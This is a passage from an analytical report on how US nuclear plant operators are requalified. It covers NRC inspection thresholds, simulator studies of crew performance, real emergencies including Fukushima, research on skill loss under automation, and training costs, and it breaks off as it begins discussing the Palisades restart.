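When a crew fails, a plant with six crews loses a sixth of its shift staff until the retest, and the other crews have to cover. This puts some pressure on examiners to be lenient, and more pressure to pass the crew on the retest. Guidance that the NRC issued in 2005 counters this pressure. When inspectors judge how serious a set of crew failures is, they consider whether the company retrained the crews before putting them back on shift.

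### What inspectors look at

The NRC approves each initial licensing examination in advance, but it checks requalification programmes by sampling them. Under the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2025), inspectors at each site observe operators in the real control room four times a year, and training or examinations another four times. The procedure allots 16 hours to each set of four observations. In the example, the six crews together have 1,920 hours of training a year, so inspectors would see less than 1% of it.

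A more thorough inspection normally follows every other year. According to the NRC's *Oversight Program*, inspectors check whether the company properly evaluates what trainees have learned and whether it revises the training based on how people perform at work. An earlier edition of the procedure called for a qualified licensing examiner on the team, and the NRC used the results partly to decide whether to give examinations itself. Inspectors also check how the company tests and maintains the simulator because, as the NRC (2012) explained, crews cannot train or take tests realistically on one that does not behave like the plant.

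Findings also depend on how many operators or crews fail. The NRC's 2005 guidance set a 20% threshold for individual results, exceeded, for example, when more than a fifth of operators failed the walkthrough. A single operator failing the operating test was not a finding. For crews, inspectors considered the share that failed, the retraining and the previous year's results. A further step in the NRC's procedure for ranking findings is to check whether more than 40% of individuals failed their examinations or more than 40% of crews failed their simulator scenarios. The NRC reissued the technical basis for these rankings on 30 April 2026, so the older 20% figure in particular needs checking against the new text.

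Applying both figures to a plant with six crews gives the following result.

| Crews that fail | Share | Over 20%? | Over 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | No | No |
| 2 | 33% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | Yes |

If each crew has five licensed operators, the plant has 30 people to test. Seven individual failures would put the failure rate over 20%, and 13 would put it over 40%.

With only six crews, the percentage that fail is a crude measure of a plant's performance. Suppose each crew has a one-in-five chance of failing, which most people would consider a serious weakness, and the crews' results are independent. Two or more crews would fail in about 34% of years, and three or more in about 10%, so the plant would usually stay under both thresholds. At a good plant, where each crew has a one-in-twenty chance of failing, two or more would fail in about 3% of years, so false alarms would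 be uncommon.

Real crews' results are not independent, because the crews share instructors, procedures and a simulator. If the instructors have taught something badly, several crews may fail in the same year, and the thresholds are better at catching that. They are poor at detecting one weak crew, because even if it fails every year, it adds only 17% to each year's failure rate. Someone has to check which crews failed as well as how many, which may be why inspectors also consider the previous year's results.

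These rankings cover only the training programme. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2005) explains that inspectors count an operator's mistake in a real event as part of that event. This avoids punishing a company twice, but someone still has to ask whether the mistake began in training.

### When the test goes wrong

In 2001, four of the seven crews (57%) at Indian Point 2, a plant north of New York City, failed their annual simulator tests. That rate is well above either threshold. The result was bad for the plant, but its examiners deserve some credit for failing those crews when passing them would have been much easier.

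A low failure rate is harder to interpret, because it may come from good crews or from a test that people know in advance. The risk of leaks is greater in requalification than in initial licensing, because crews take their tests over several weeks and members of the first crew work alongside members of the last. If the company uses one scenario throughout, a casual remark can reveal it to later crews. Section 55.49 of the NRC's rules forbids any activity that compromises a test, whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

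Writing a new scenario for each crew prevents this, but the company must then check every scenario on the simulator and make sure they are all equally hard. It takes less work to build several scenarios and vary their order and details, but crews may still learn the pattern. If a test always begins with one pump out for maintenance and the other pump always fails later, experienced operators will expect the failure and wait next to the switch.

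The tasks themselves can also be too easy. Some initial examinations approved by the NRC contained critical tasks that candidates may have been unable to fail. Requalification tests get less outside review, so similar mistakes could last longer.

A simulator error can make a crew fail wrongly because a valve in the model closed too slowly, or pass wrongly because the model was easier to control than the plant. Examiners need to know about such errors beforehand, which is one reason companies must disclose simulator test failures they have not yet corrected. Under the NRC's 2005 guidance, inspectors judge simulator fidelity and the security of tests and scenarios as well as the quality of the operating tests.

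### Why companies took over the examinations

Until 1994, operators had to pass an NRC examination before renewing their licences. Since then, the NRC has normally accepted a company's certificate that the operator has passed its tests. By the early 1990s most companies' requalification programmes were performing satisfactorily, and the NRC concluded that its examiners would improve safety more by inspecting those programmes than by repeating their tests.

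The numbers help explain why the NRC relies on companies to test their operators. If the NRC examined each of the 4,500 operators licensed in 2011 once per six-year licence, it would give about 750 examinations a year. The companies test all 4,500 every year. An NRC examiner would see each operator for a few hours in six years, while the company's instructors see them every few weeks and can act on what they notice. An inspector who finds that a company's tests are too easy can also improve the testing of every operator at the plant.

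The case against companies testing their own crews is mostly about incentives. The company decides how hard the test is and marks it, and if it fails a crew, it loses that crew from the shift roster. It also reports the failure rate, and a high rate can bring a finding from the NRC. Of two plants with equally good crews, the one with stricter examiners will look worse. The failure-rate thresholds are meant to detect weak training, but they also give companies a reason to set easier tests and mark them leniently.

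Companies do have reasons to mark honestly. They could lose the plant in an accident, and managers who don't know which crews are weak can't do much to improve them. At Indian Point 2, the company's tests did produce an embarrassing result. But the benefit of strict marking is uncertain and years away, while the loss of a failed crew is almost immediate and hardest on a company that is short of operators.

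The change seems reasonable for teaching and for most of the testing, since no regulator could have as much contact with operators as their companies do. Its weakness is that outsiders rarely check how strictly a company grades its operators. The NRC could check, because Section 55.59 still lets it give the written examination and operating test itself instead of accepting the company's certificate. If it tested one randomly chosen crew at each plant every few years, using its own scenario, it could compare its grades with the company's for a small fraction of the cost of the old system.

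## Evidence that trained crews can take over when automation fails

The companies' own test results are weak evidence that crews could handle a real emergency. Better evidence has to come from other sources, including the industry-wide accident record, outside researchers' experiments with licensed crews, a few plant emergencies in which automation failed, and studies of what people forget when a machine does their work.

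### Fewer trips and fewer near misses

The average American reactor tripped automatically several times a year in the early 1980s, but less than once a year by the 2000s.

Near misses have also become rarer. Analysts in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* estimate how close events at American plants came to damaging a reactor core. If a pump or generator was out of order, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. A rise of at least one in a million makes the fault a "precursor". *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. With about 95 reactors running, that is about one precursor per reactor every 13 years.

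Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the improvement came from training. After Three Mile Island, the industry changed its procedures, control rooms, simulators and maintenance in the same years, and plants began to share reports of their failures. The NRC imposed many of these changes on every plant, so there is no group of untrained crews for comparison. A researcher could compare companies that acquired simulators earlier and later in the 1980s, but the early buyers probably also spent more on maintenance.

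The precursor count also measures equipment reliability better than crew skill. Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment, and none of Hunter's short descriptions of the ten mentions a mistake in the control room. Crews could lose much of their skill without raising the count until something broke and they had to respond.

Hunter found no significant rise in precursors over the decade and took this as a sign that the companies' risk management and the NRC's oversight were working. Both may be working, but serious events are now so rare that a ten-year trend could hardly show it if they weren't. Two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the decade's total precursor risk.

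Similarly, a good NRC rating is reassuring about a plant as a whole, but it does not show what the night crew would do if the automatic controls failed. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that five reactors were in the second-highest of the NRC's five performance categories and none was lower. Hope Creek in New Jersey was one of the five because the company had not properly dealt with water leaking into a diesel generator's oil.

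### Fourteen crews at Halden

Fourteen licensed crews from one plant each spent three days at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, in the autumn of 2006. An international group later used recordings of these sessions to test methods of human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. Teams of analysts who had not seen the results predicted how the crews would perform.

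The crews were experienced but had to work in an unfamiliar simulator. According to the NRC's second report on the study, the 34 operators who answered a question about their careers had worked at the plant for 21 years on average. The simulator had screens, while their own control rooms had panels of switches and gauges, and they had eight hours to get used to it. Each crew had three people, without the turbine operator they would have had at their own plant.

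The researchers ran an easy and a hard version of each of two accidents, a ruptured steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2016) lists the failures for each task. Three pairs of results show what made the difference.

| Task | What the crew could see | Crews that missed the limit |
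|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator | Normal radiation alarms | 1 of 14 |
| The same task | Radiation readings missing | 7 of 14 |
| Close the block valve behind a leaking relief valve | Panel correctly showed the relief valve open | 0 of 7 |
| The same task | Panel wrongly showed it closed | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators boil dry | Working level gauges | 0 of 10 |
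| The same task | Two of three gauges stuck too high | 7 of 10 |

The block valve result is the clearest. The researchers gave half the crews a true reading and half a false one. All seven crews with the false reading failed, and all seven with the true reading succeeded. If the reading had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in the false-reading group would have been about one in 3,400. Training did not make up for the false reading within the five minutes allowed. The same kind of false reading had misled the crew at Three Mile Island 27 years earlier.

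In the loss of feedwater, the crews had to start "feed and bleed", in which they pump water into the reactor and let steam out through its relief valves. Their procedure told them to begin when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the gauges stuck just above 12% while the true level fell to zero, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never have started. All seven crews that missed the first limit started feed and bleed within the next 25 minutes, so they eventually realized the readings were wrong.

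In the harder tube rupture, a steam pipe broke at the same moment and valves closed automatically to isolate it. With the steam lines shut, the instruments on them could no longer detect radiation from the leak. According to the NRC's first report on the study, few if any crews considered this. After starting the first emergency procedure, they took almost 21 minutes on average to reach the procedure for a ruptured tube, compared with seven minutes in the easy version. Once they knew what was wrong, they took about six minutes to isolate the steam generator, only a minute longer than in the easy version.

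Most of the crews that succeeded noticed that the water level in one steam generator was rising and reasoned that a tube must be leaking. This was not part of the procedure step they were on. In Rasmussen's terms, they had moved from rule-based to knowledge-based behaviour.

Crews took between 10 and 21 minutes to isolate the steam generator in the easy version, where the limit was 20, and between 20 and 45 minutes in the hard version, where the limit was 25. One crew was in the faster half on the easy version, at about 14 minutes, but the slowest on the hard one. The only crew that failed the easy version passed the hard one. A company that tests a crew on one familiar accident may therefore learn little about how that crew would handle a confusing one.

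### Four American crews on their own simulator

A second study used four crews at an American plant, each with five licensed members, on the simulator where they normally trained. There were fewer crews than at Halden, but they knew the control room, so their mistakes are harder to blame on unfamiliar equipment.

In the first scenario, all the main feedwater pumps stopped and three of the four backup pumps failed. The fourth appeared to be working, but an open valve was diverting its water, and the control room had no indicator for that valve. The plant's computer therefore gave no warning that the reactor was losing its means of removing heat.

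None of the four crews was misled. They tripped the reactor by hand within 51 seconds and started feed and bleed 10 to 17 minutes later, according to the NRC's report. They had 45 minutes, so the slowest crew had about 28 to spare. They had an advantage, because the plant had once found such a valve in the wrong position and had trained them on similar faults.

Then a steam generator tube ruptured as the crews restored the feedwater. The water they were adding hid the leak, and there was too little steam flow to set off the radiation alarms. The crews had 40 minutes to isolate the steam generator and control the pressure, and three of the four took longer or did not finish. Two of those three still kept the relief valve from opening, so only one crew failed when judged by the effect on the plant. That crew misjudged the state of a cooling loop and left an injection pump running.

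The crews trained on tube ruptures several times a year and on the loss of feedwater at least once every two years, yet they did worse on the tube rupture. They had never practised the two events together, and higher-priority procedures kept three of the crews from reaching the tube rupture procedure. Two crews isolated the steam generator from memory while still working through another procedure.

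The second scenario is the closest to a failure of automation. An electrical panel failed, and the crew had to take manual control of two steam generators, the pressurizer and the control rods. When the reactor tripped, the plant also lost cooling to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. If these seals overheat, they can leak reactor water. The crew had to stop the coolant pumps promptly and start a separate pump to protect the seals. So many alarms were sounding that the loss of cooling was hard to see, and all four crews failed at this task.

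In the last scenario, a tube ruptured with nothing else wrong. The three crews that completed it had two to three hours available, and all three succeeded.

### What the counts can support

Although these studies are large for this kind of research, they are small for estimating how often crews fail. If crews failed a task one time in ten, there would still be about a 23% chance that all 14 crews in a study succeeded. A plant's safety analysis may assume that operators fail once in a thousand attempts, and no study of this size could confirm that rate.

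The failure counts may also make crews look worse than they are. The researchers made some scenarios much harder than a normal safety analysis would assume and often set stricter time limits. Liao and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of safety at working plants.

The analysts' results are less comforting. For the hardest tasks, many teams predicted fewer failures than the crews had. Different teams' estimates for the same Halden task often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. A company that credits a manual action based on such an estimate could easily be wrong, which supports the NRC's policy of having every crew demonstrate the action on a simulator.

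The recordings also show how crews went wrong. Some followed a procedure word for word although they understood that it did not fit, and even waited for conditions to get worse so that the procedure's wording would apply. Liao and colleagues suggest that operators under stress do this to save mental effort. Some checked whether a reading was rising or falling, moved on, and missed that it had reversed. Others sent a colleague to do a separate job and then did not take in his report because they were thinking about something else. Simple slips were usually easier to correct than a mistaken view of what was happening.

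### Records from everyday training

Recording what crews do in ordinary training can provide a larger sample. The NRC built a database for this, the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application (SACADA). The company that runs the South Texas Project has used it since 2013, and the NRC was still inviting other companies to join ten years later.

Instructors divide each scenario into small tasks, such as reporting an alarm, choosing a procedure or starting a pump. For each task they record the conditions that might make it harder, including workload, time pressure and how clear the signals are. Plant staff then enter the crew's results in a database. In 2021, one version of the database held about 18,000 results from a single type of Westinghouse plant. The NRC has published performance statistics for data up to March 2019.

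In *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021) used feed and bleed as an example to show how such data can be applied. In one analysis, they divided the job into three tasks and looked up how often crews had failed at similar tasks.

| Task | Failures | Attempts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the reactor is losing its means of removing heat | 2 | 155 | 1.3% |
| Choose the right procedure and decide to act | 4 | 1,169 | 0.34% |
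| Carry out the actions | 1 | 420 | 0.24% |

The crew has to succeed at all three steps, so multiplying the success rates gives a 98.1% chance of success and an estimated 1.9% chance of failure. Two other teams used the same database and got failure rates of 3.9% and 6.1%, partly because they defined the job differently and partly because they disagreed about which past tasks were similar enough to count. The team that got 6.1% accepted only exact matches and found that deciding had the highest failure rate of the steps, at 5.3%.

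The three estimates are based on only seven failures in more than 1,700 attempts, and one more failure to notice the problem would raise the first from 1.9% to about 2.5%. They are still far more precise than any estimate 14 crews could provide.

South Korea has a similar system, called HuREX, in which specialists review recordings of the training instead of relying on plant staff. In its data from one modern reactor design, operators made mistakes about four times in 10,000 when gathering information, and about 4.5 times as often when they had other urgent tasks. Operators and their colleagues missed between half and nine-tenths of errors in their own checks, depending on the type of task. Having a second person at the panels helped less than one might expect.

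Like the companies' own tests, both databases are limited because crews in training expect something to fail. The three analyses of SACADA also group tasks by their conditions rather than by how long ago the crew last practised them, so they cannot show how quickly skills fade.

### Real emergencies

Most takeovers at working plants are too minor to attract attention. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire and the reactor tripped. The feedwater control system then switched itself to manual, which stopped the valves from closing down as they should after a trip. Too much cold water went into the steam generators, and the reactor cooled until its falling pressure set off the emergency injection signal. The operators acted too late to prevent the signal, but they reduced the flow by hand and the pressure recovered before the injection pumps delivered any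 water. According to Hunter, the risk was too low for the event to count as a precursor.

The crew at H. B. Robinson in South Carolina did worse on 28 March 2010. An electrical cable failed and started a fire, a breaker that should have cut off the current did not open, and the reactor tripped. Some steam valves had lost power and stayed open, so the reactor cooled faster than the crew realised. The fault also closed a valve that supplied cooling water to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. An automatic switch to a backup water tank then failed, which threatened the seals' other source of cooling. Working instruments in the control room showed these problems, but the operators were slow to notice them. About four hours later, while trying to restore the electrical system, they sent current back into the damaged circuit and started a second fire.

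These operators held licences and had passed their requalification tests. The event resembles the scenario that all four American crews failed, in which an electrical fault kept everyone busy while the pump seals lost their cooling. The real event could have been bad luck, and the simulator test of four crews could have been unfair, but together they suggest that crews are weakest when they are occupied with one fault while a less noticeable one matters more.

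At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the operators of unit 1 lacked experience with equipment they needed, the isolation condenser. This large tank of water condenses steam from the reactor and returns the water by gravity, without pumps. It started automatically after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The operators turned it off and on because it was cooling the reactor faster than their procedures allowed, and it happened to be off when the tsunami flooded the plant and cut the power. The loss of power also made the condenser's control system signal its valves to close, as it was designed to do when it detected a fault.

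The panels went dark, and the operators could not tell whether the condenser was working. They had little or no experience of running it. In the evening some indicator lights came back, and the operators opened the valves and saw steam, a sign of cooling. When the steam stopped, they feared the tank was empty and closed a valve again. The site's managers continued to believe for hours that the condenser was cooling the reactor. Later analyses concluded that the core began to melt that evening.

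Better training might not have saved unit 1, because some of the valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them without power. But people who knew the condenser well would probably have realised sooner that it was off and started looking for another way to get water into the reactor.

The neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, provides the best evidence for human fallback. The tsunami destroyed the pumps that carried heat to the sea at three of its four reactors, but the plant still had one outside power line and working lights and instruments in its control rooms. Operators kept pumping water into the reactors with equipment meant for other purposes, while the site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, had his staff find replacement motors and run temporary cables to the damaged pumps. *How the Other Fukushima Plant Survived* (Gulati, Casto and Krontiris, 2014) describes about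 200 workers laying some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand. Masuda changed the order of the work when pressure began to rise faster in a different reactor. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by the morning of 15 March.

No automatic system could have done this. But Daini is weaker evidence for licensing and requalification than it first appears. Maintenance staff and engineers, who do not take an operator's examination, did much of the decisive work, and the American simulator standard does not cover emergencies that last for days. The staff could also see what the reactors were doing and had about three days to respond, advantages that their colleagues at Daiichi lacked.

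### What people lose when a machine does the work

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on operators in automated factories and power plants. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate. The operator has to watch a process that almost never fails, which people do badly, and take over when it fails.

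Bainbridge thought taking over would be hard for several reasons. Manual skills fade without use, and so does the ability to recall knowledge quickly. An operator who has only been watching a process also has to work out its current state when she has the least time to do so, whereas one who has been controlling it already knows. The first operators of an automated plant may manage well because they learned by running it themselves, but their successors will not have had that chance. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. American reactors fit that description because they now rarely trip.

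Bainbridge's paper makes its argument without an experiment, and later tests support only parts of it. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people perform worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the machine chose or carried out the response rather than only presenting information.

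Many such experiments test novices on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among professional operators on a full nuclear simulator and did not find it. Experienced crews may be better at keeping track of a machine's work. However, an experiment of this kind lasts days at most, so it can show whether automation distracts a skilled crew but not whether ten years of automation would make the crew less skilled.

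In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots rarely flew by hand at work, but their control of the aircraft and their scanning of the instruments were mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, remembering the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said their minds wandered while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks. The study was small and had no measurements from earlier in the pilots' careers, so it cannot prove that automation caused the weakness.

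The most direct evidence on artificial intelligence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four clinics in Poland that had introduced software to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. The study covered only examinations done without the software, in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after.

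| Examinations without AI | Number | Patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by six percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations, so inexperience does not explain the drop. But the clinics did not assign patients to the two periods at random, and the later patients may have had fewer growths or busier doctors. If the software caused the drop, it did so within months, among doctors who still did the same job every day.

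The colonoscopy result may be a better warning for control rooms than the study of pilots. An AI aid that points out the important alarm or suggests a diagnosis would take over noticing and interpreting, where the Halden and American crews were already weakest. None of the nuclear studies followed a crew that had relied on such an aid for months and then lost it. A company that installs one could fill this gap by testing crews in the simulator without the aid, both before they first use it and afterward, and comparing the results.

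### Whether yearly practice is enough

The results from simulators, pilots and colonoscopy agree fairly well that people keep well-practised hand movements for a long time but more easily lose the ability to notice a weak signal, remember a rarely used procedure or work out what an odd set of readings means. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) found a similar difference between physical and mental tasks in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, which pooled 189 results from 53 studies. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

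By that measure, practising once a year would not be enough for diagnosis or for any procedure the crew never uses at work. American operators train more often than that, but the NRC's rule requires some items only once every two years.

The American study gives some support for the two-year interval. All four crews started feed and bleed in good time, although they may have gone up to two years without practising it. They had a clear procedure and had met a similar fault before. They practised tube ruptures more often but still had trouble with this one, because they had to recognise a familiar accident in unfamiliar conditions. To train that skill, a company would probably gain more from varying the scenarios than from repeating the standard ones more often. It could hide the usual alarm, add a false reading or start a second fault while the crew is handling the first.

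How often crews should practise each skill is still mostly a matter of judgement. A plant with six crews could test this cheaply by having some practise a task every three months and others every year, then giving them all the same unannounced scenario. Six crews would be too few to settle the question, but several plants could begin to answer it by pooling their results in a database like SACADA.

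## What the regime costs

More practice costs a company more because it pays one crew to train while another runs the plant. By the estimate below, keeping licensed people able to take over at an 805-megawatt reactor costs about $5 million a year, or 84 cents per megawatt-hour. Their hours on ordinary duty bring the total to about $10 million a year. The same arrangements would cost a five-megawatt reactor more than $250 per megawatt-hour.

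The estimate is based on advertised and official pay, a few NRC figures, and assumptions for anything these sources don't cover. It leaves out the rest of the plant's workforce, interest on the simulator, and the annual fee that every plant pays the NRC for general oversight.

### Why one reactor needs six crews

An operator must be at the controls all 8,760 hours of the year. In the training calendar worked out earlier, each operator has 1,560 hours a year for shifts. Dividing 8,760 by 1,560 gives 5.6, so the plant needs six crews. Without the 320 hours of requalification, it would need 4.7, or five in practice. The company must therefore pay for about one extra crew because of requalification, in addition to the instructors.

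The staffing rule requires four licensed people at a single running reactor, and the NRC's example crew has five. Six crews of five would need 30 people, including 12 senior operators. Many plants have more than 30, partly because some instructors and managers keep their licences. In 2011 the United States had about 43 licensed operators per reactor.

### Pay, equipment and examinations

Reactor operators earned an average of $121,240 a year, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics table from about 2024. Wagedex, which republishes the bureau's figures, gives an average of $121,380 for May 2025. Senior operators earn much more. An undated Constellation advertisement for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland offers them total pay from $191,000, including a bonus, a premium for holding the licence, and overtime. In July 2026 Constellation was offering instructors $139,500 to $155,000. The estimate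 assumes that benefits and payroll taxes add 30% to all pay.

The NRC's *Task I.A.4*, a review of simulator improvements from the early 1980s, priced a simulator at $7 million and its upkeep at three staff-years a year. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since then, which would make the price $21 million, but computers have become far cheaper, so the estimate uses the midpoint of the two figures, $14 million. Simpler simulators cost much less. Energy Northwest, in Washington State, spent just under $1 million on a simulated small-reactor control room for college courses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Students get boost to high-pay careers with Tri-Cities nuclear simulator*. That simulator does not have to match a particular plant closely enough for licensing tests.

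Training new operators is another large cost. From 2022 to 2024, about 440 people a year took the licensing examination, or nearly five for each reactor. An undated advertisement on Energy Jobline offers senior operator trainees $116,100 to $129,000 a year. At the midpoint of that range, a trainee costs about $239,000 in pay and benefits over an assumed 18 months of training. A trainee who drops out halfway has cost the company about $120,000.

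Examinations take a lot of skilled time. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2025), a report on one licensing examination in Michigan, lists five examiners, a week of checking the draft on site and a week of operating tests. If all five attended both weeks and spent as long again on preparation and grading, they worked 800 hours. Travers used a rate of $140 an hour in 1999. Doubling that for inflation puts the examiners' time at $224,000, assuming the NRC charges the company for it. The company also needs perhaps a staff-year to write the papers and scenarios. The NRC's routine observations of operators take 32 hours a year, or about $9,000 at the same rate.

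The remaining inputs differ between the low, central and high cases.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed people | 24 | 30 | 43 | Staffing rule; example crew; 2011 average |
| Instructors | 6 | 8 | 12 | Assumption |
| Simulator price, spread over 20 years | $7 million | $14 million | $21 million | NRC price with different allowances for inflation; lifetime assumed |
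| Simulator upkeep, staff-years | 3 | 3 | 5 | NRC; high figure assumed |
| Trainees starting each year | 4 | 6, one leaving halfway | 8 | Assumption |
| Years between examinations | 3 | 2 | 1 | Assumption |

### The yearly total

The reactor in the estimate has the same output as Palisades, which is 805 megawatts according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). At an assumed 90% of capacity, it would produce about 6.35 million megawatt-hours a year. The table includes a second decimal place only so that the columns add up.

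| Yearly cost in $ million | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews' time in training | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.43 |
| Instructors | 1.15 | 1.53 | 2.30 |
| Simulator purchase | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Simulator upkeep | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Training new operators | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.91 |
| Examinations and NRC observation | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Keeping people able to take over | 4.01 | 5.32 | 8.07 |
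| Crews' time on shift | 4.04 | 4.83 | 6.98 |
| Total | 8.05 | 10.15 | 15.05 |
| Takeover ability, per megawatt-hour | $0.63 | $0.84 | $1.27 |
| Total, per megawatt-hour | $1.27 | $1.60 | $2.37 |

The cost of human fallback depends on whether the plant could run without operators. American plants cannot, so a company would have to pay for most of the hours on shift anyway, and the extra cost is closer to $5 million. Even that is a little too high, because simulator training also teaches crews skills they use in ordinary work. If a plant could run unattended and kept a crew only in case its automation failed, the fallback would cost the full $10 million.

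Travers valued electricity at $25 per megawatt-hour in 1999. Even at that old price, $5.32 million is about 3% of the value of the plant's yearly output, or 11 days of revenue. By preventing one long shutdown, a crew can therefore save the plant the cost of a year of the crew's training, even if it never faces a serious accident.

The 1999 analysis also shows how a company can save money without reducing training. Applicants once had to make five power changes on the real reactor, each of which lost an estimated 100 megawatt-hours of generation. Together, the five changes cost an estimated $12,500 per applicant, or almost $6.9 million a year for the expected 550 applicants. Companies could save most of that by using the simulator. They also spent about 480 staff hours a year each on a regular report on simulator tests. The NRC proposed to drop the report because its staff had found it of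 little use, though companies still had to run the tests.

### The same crew on a small reactor

Most of these costs are the same for a smaller reactor. The staffing rule sets crew size by the number of reactors, not their output, and plants of any size need crews around the clock. In the table below, each reactor has the same 30 licensed people, instructors and simulator as in the central case.

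| Reactor | Takeover ability, per megawatt-hour | All licensed staff and training, per megawatt-hour | One operator's post, per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 megawatts | $0.84 | $1.60 | $0.15 |
| 80 megawatts | $8 | $16 | $1.50 |
| 5 megawatts | $135 | $257 | $24 |

The last column is the pay and benefits of the six people needed to keep one operator's post filled around the clock. At five megawatts, that post alone costs almost as much as Travers's 1999 price for the electricity. Cutting the crew from five people to two would lower the plant's staffing bill, but the bill would still be large. A company can save on the simulator and instructors, since a simple reactor has fewer systems to copy and fewer accidents to teach, but small developers still buy simulators. *Nuclear Reactor Developer Commissions High-Fidelity Training Simulator*, a notice from the Halldale Group, describes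 a full-scope simulator that GSE Solutions is building for Hadron Energy's micro-reactor.

Companies can also put several reactors on one site. The plant that Energy Northwest plans in Washington State would start with four reactors of 80 megawatts each. If one crew could run all four, the cost of licensed staff and training would fall from $16 to $4 per megawatt-hour. The company expects to employ at least 100 people there, or one for every 3.2 megawatts, compared with an expected 600 at Palisades, or one for every 1.3 megawatts.

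A very small plant must either share a crew with other reactors on its site or operate under a rule that allows a smaller crew. Employing fewer operators saves so much money that the plant's owner has a strong reason to argue that they are unnecessary, whether or not the design supports that claim.

### What the NRC expected from better simulators

After Three Mile Island, the NRC had to decide how urgently to improve simulators. In Task I.A.4, it assumed that 62 new simulators would be enough for 134 operating and planned reactors, since neighbouring reactors could share them.

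Buying the simulators and writing new training materials would cost about $470 million. Upkeep over the reactors' remaining lives, about 28 years on average, would cost another $530 million. The NRC's own work would add about $10 million, for a total of $1,010 million.

To calculate the benefit, analysts at Pacific Northwest Laboratory assumed that realistic simulators would reduce operators' errors by 30%, then estimated how much less often a core would melt.

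| Reactor type | Core melts per reactor-year before | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurized water | 8.2 in 100,000 | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| Boiling water | 3.7 in 100,000 | 0.59 in 100,000 |

Over the remaining lives of all 134 reactors, these reductions add up to about 0.04 core melts, or roughly a 4% chance that the programme would prevent one. Analysts estimated that the public would avoid 150,000 man-rem of radiation (the dose added up over everyone exposed), or about 150 man-rem for every $1 million spent. The NRC gave the work high priority, saying the reduction in risk was so large that any reasonable error in the cost would hardly change the ranking.

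The NRC was right that the cost estimate mattered less than the risk estimate, but the risk estimate depended on a 30% reduction in operators' errors that it had not measured. The analysts had no studies linking a simulator's realism to errors, so they relied on engineering judgement. They also consulted General Physics Corporation, which helped companies buy and maintain simulators and so had an interest in the result. If the true reduction had been 10%, the benefit would have been about 50 man-rem per $1 million.

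### Setting the cost beside an accident

Prices have more than quadrupled since 1979, so the Kemeny Commission's estimate of the cost of Three Mile Island comes to at least $4 billion to $7.4 billion today. Keeping people able to take over at every one of the roughly 95 American reactors costs about $500 million a year in the central case. One such accident therefore costs as much as 8 to 15 years of the national programme.

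To pay for itself through avoided accidents of that size alone, the training would have to prevent one every 750 to 1,400 reactor-years. For a much worse accident costing $100 billion, preventing one about every 19,000 reactor-years would be enough.

Nobody knows how many accidents the training prevents. The NRC's figure of 8.2 core melts in 100,000 reactor-years, or about one in 12,000, assumes licensed operators with some training, so it is a poor guide to reactors whose crews had none. At that rate, training could not pay for itself by preventing accidents like Three Mile Island, even if it prevented all of them. This comparison also leaves out deaths, contaminated land and the shutdown of other plants after an accident. It can still show how many accidents a company or regulator would have to believe training prevents to justify the money, and for very severe accidents that number is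 small.

### Rebuilding a crew at Palisades

Two companies are trying to restart reactors that had been permanently shut down, and their efforts show what it takes to restore the capability after it lapses. Entergy shut down Palisades in May 2022 and transferred it to Holtec for dismantling, but Holtec then decided to reopen it. By that time, according to Holtec, the training building was awaiting demolition.

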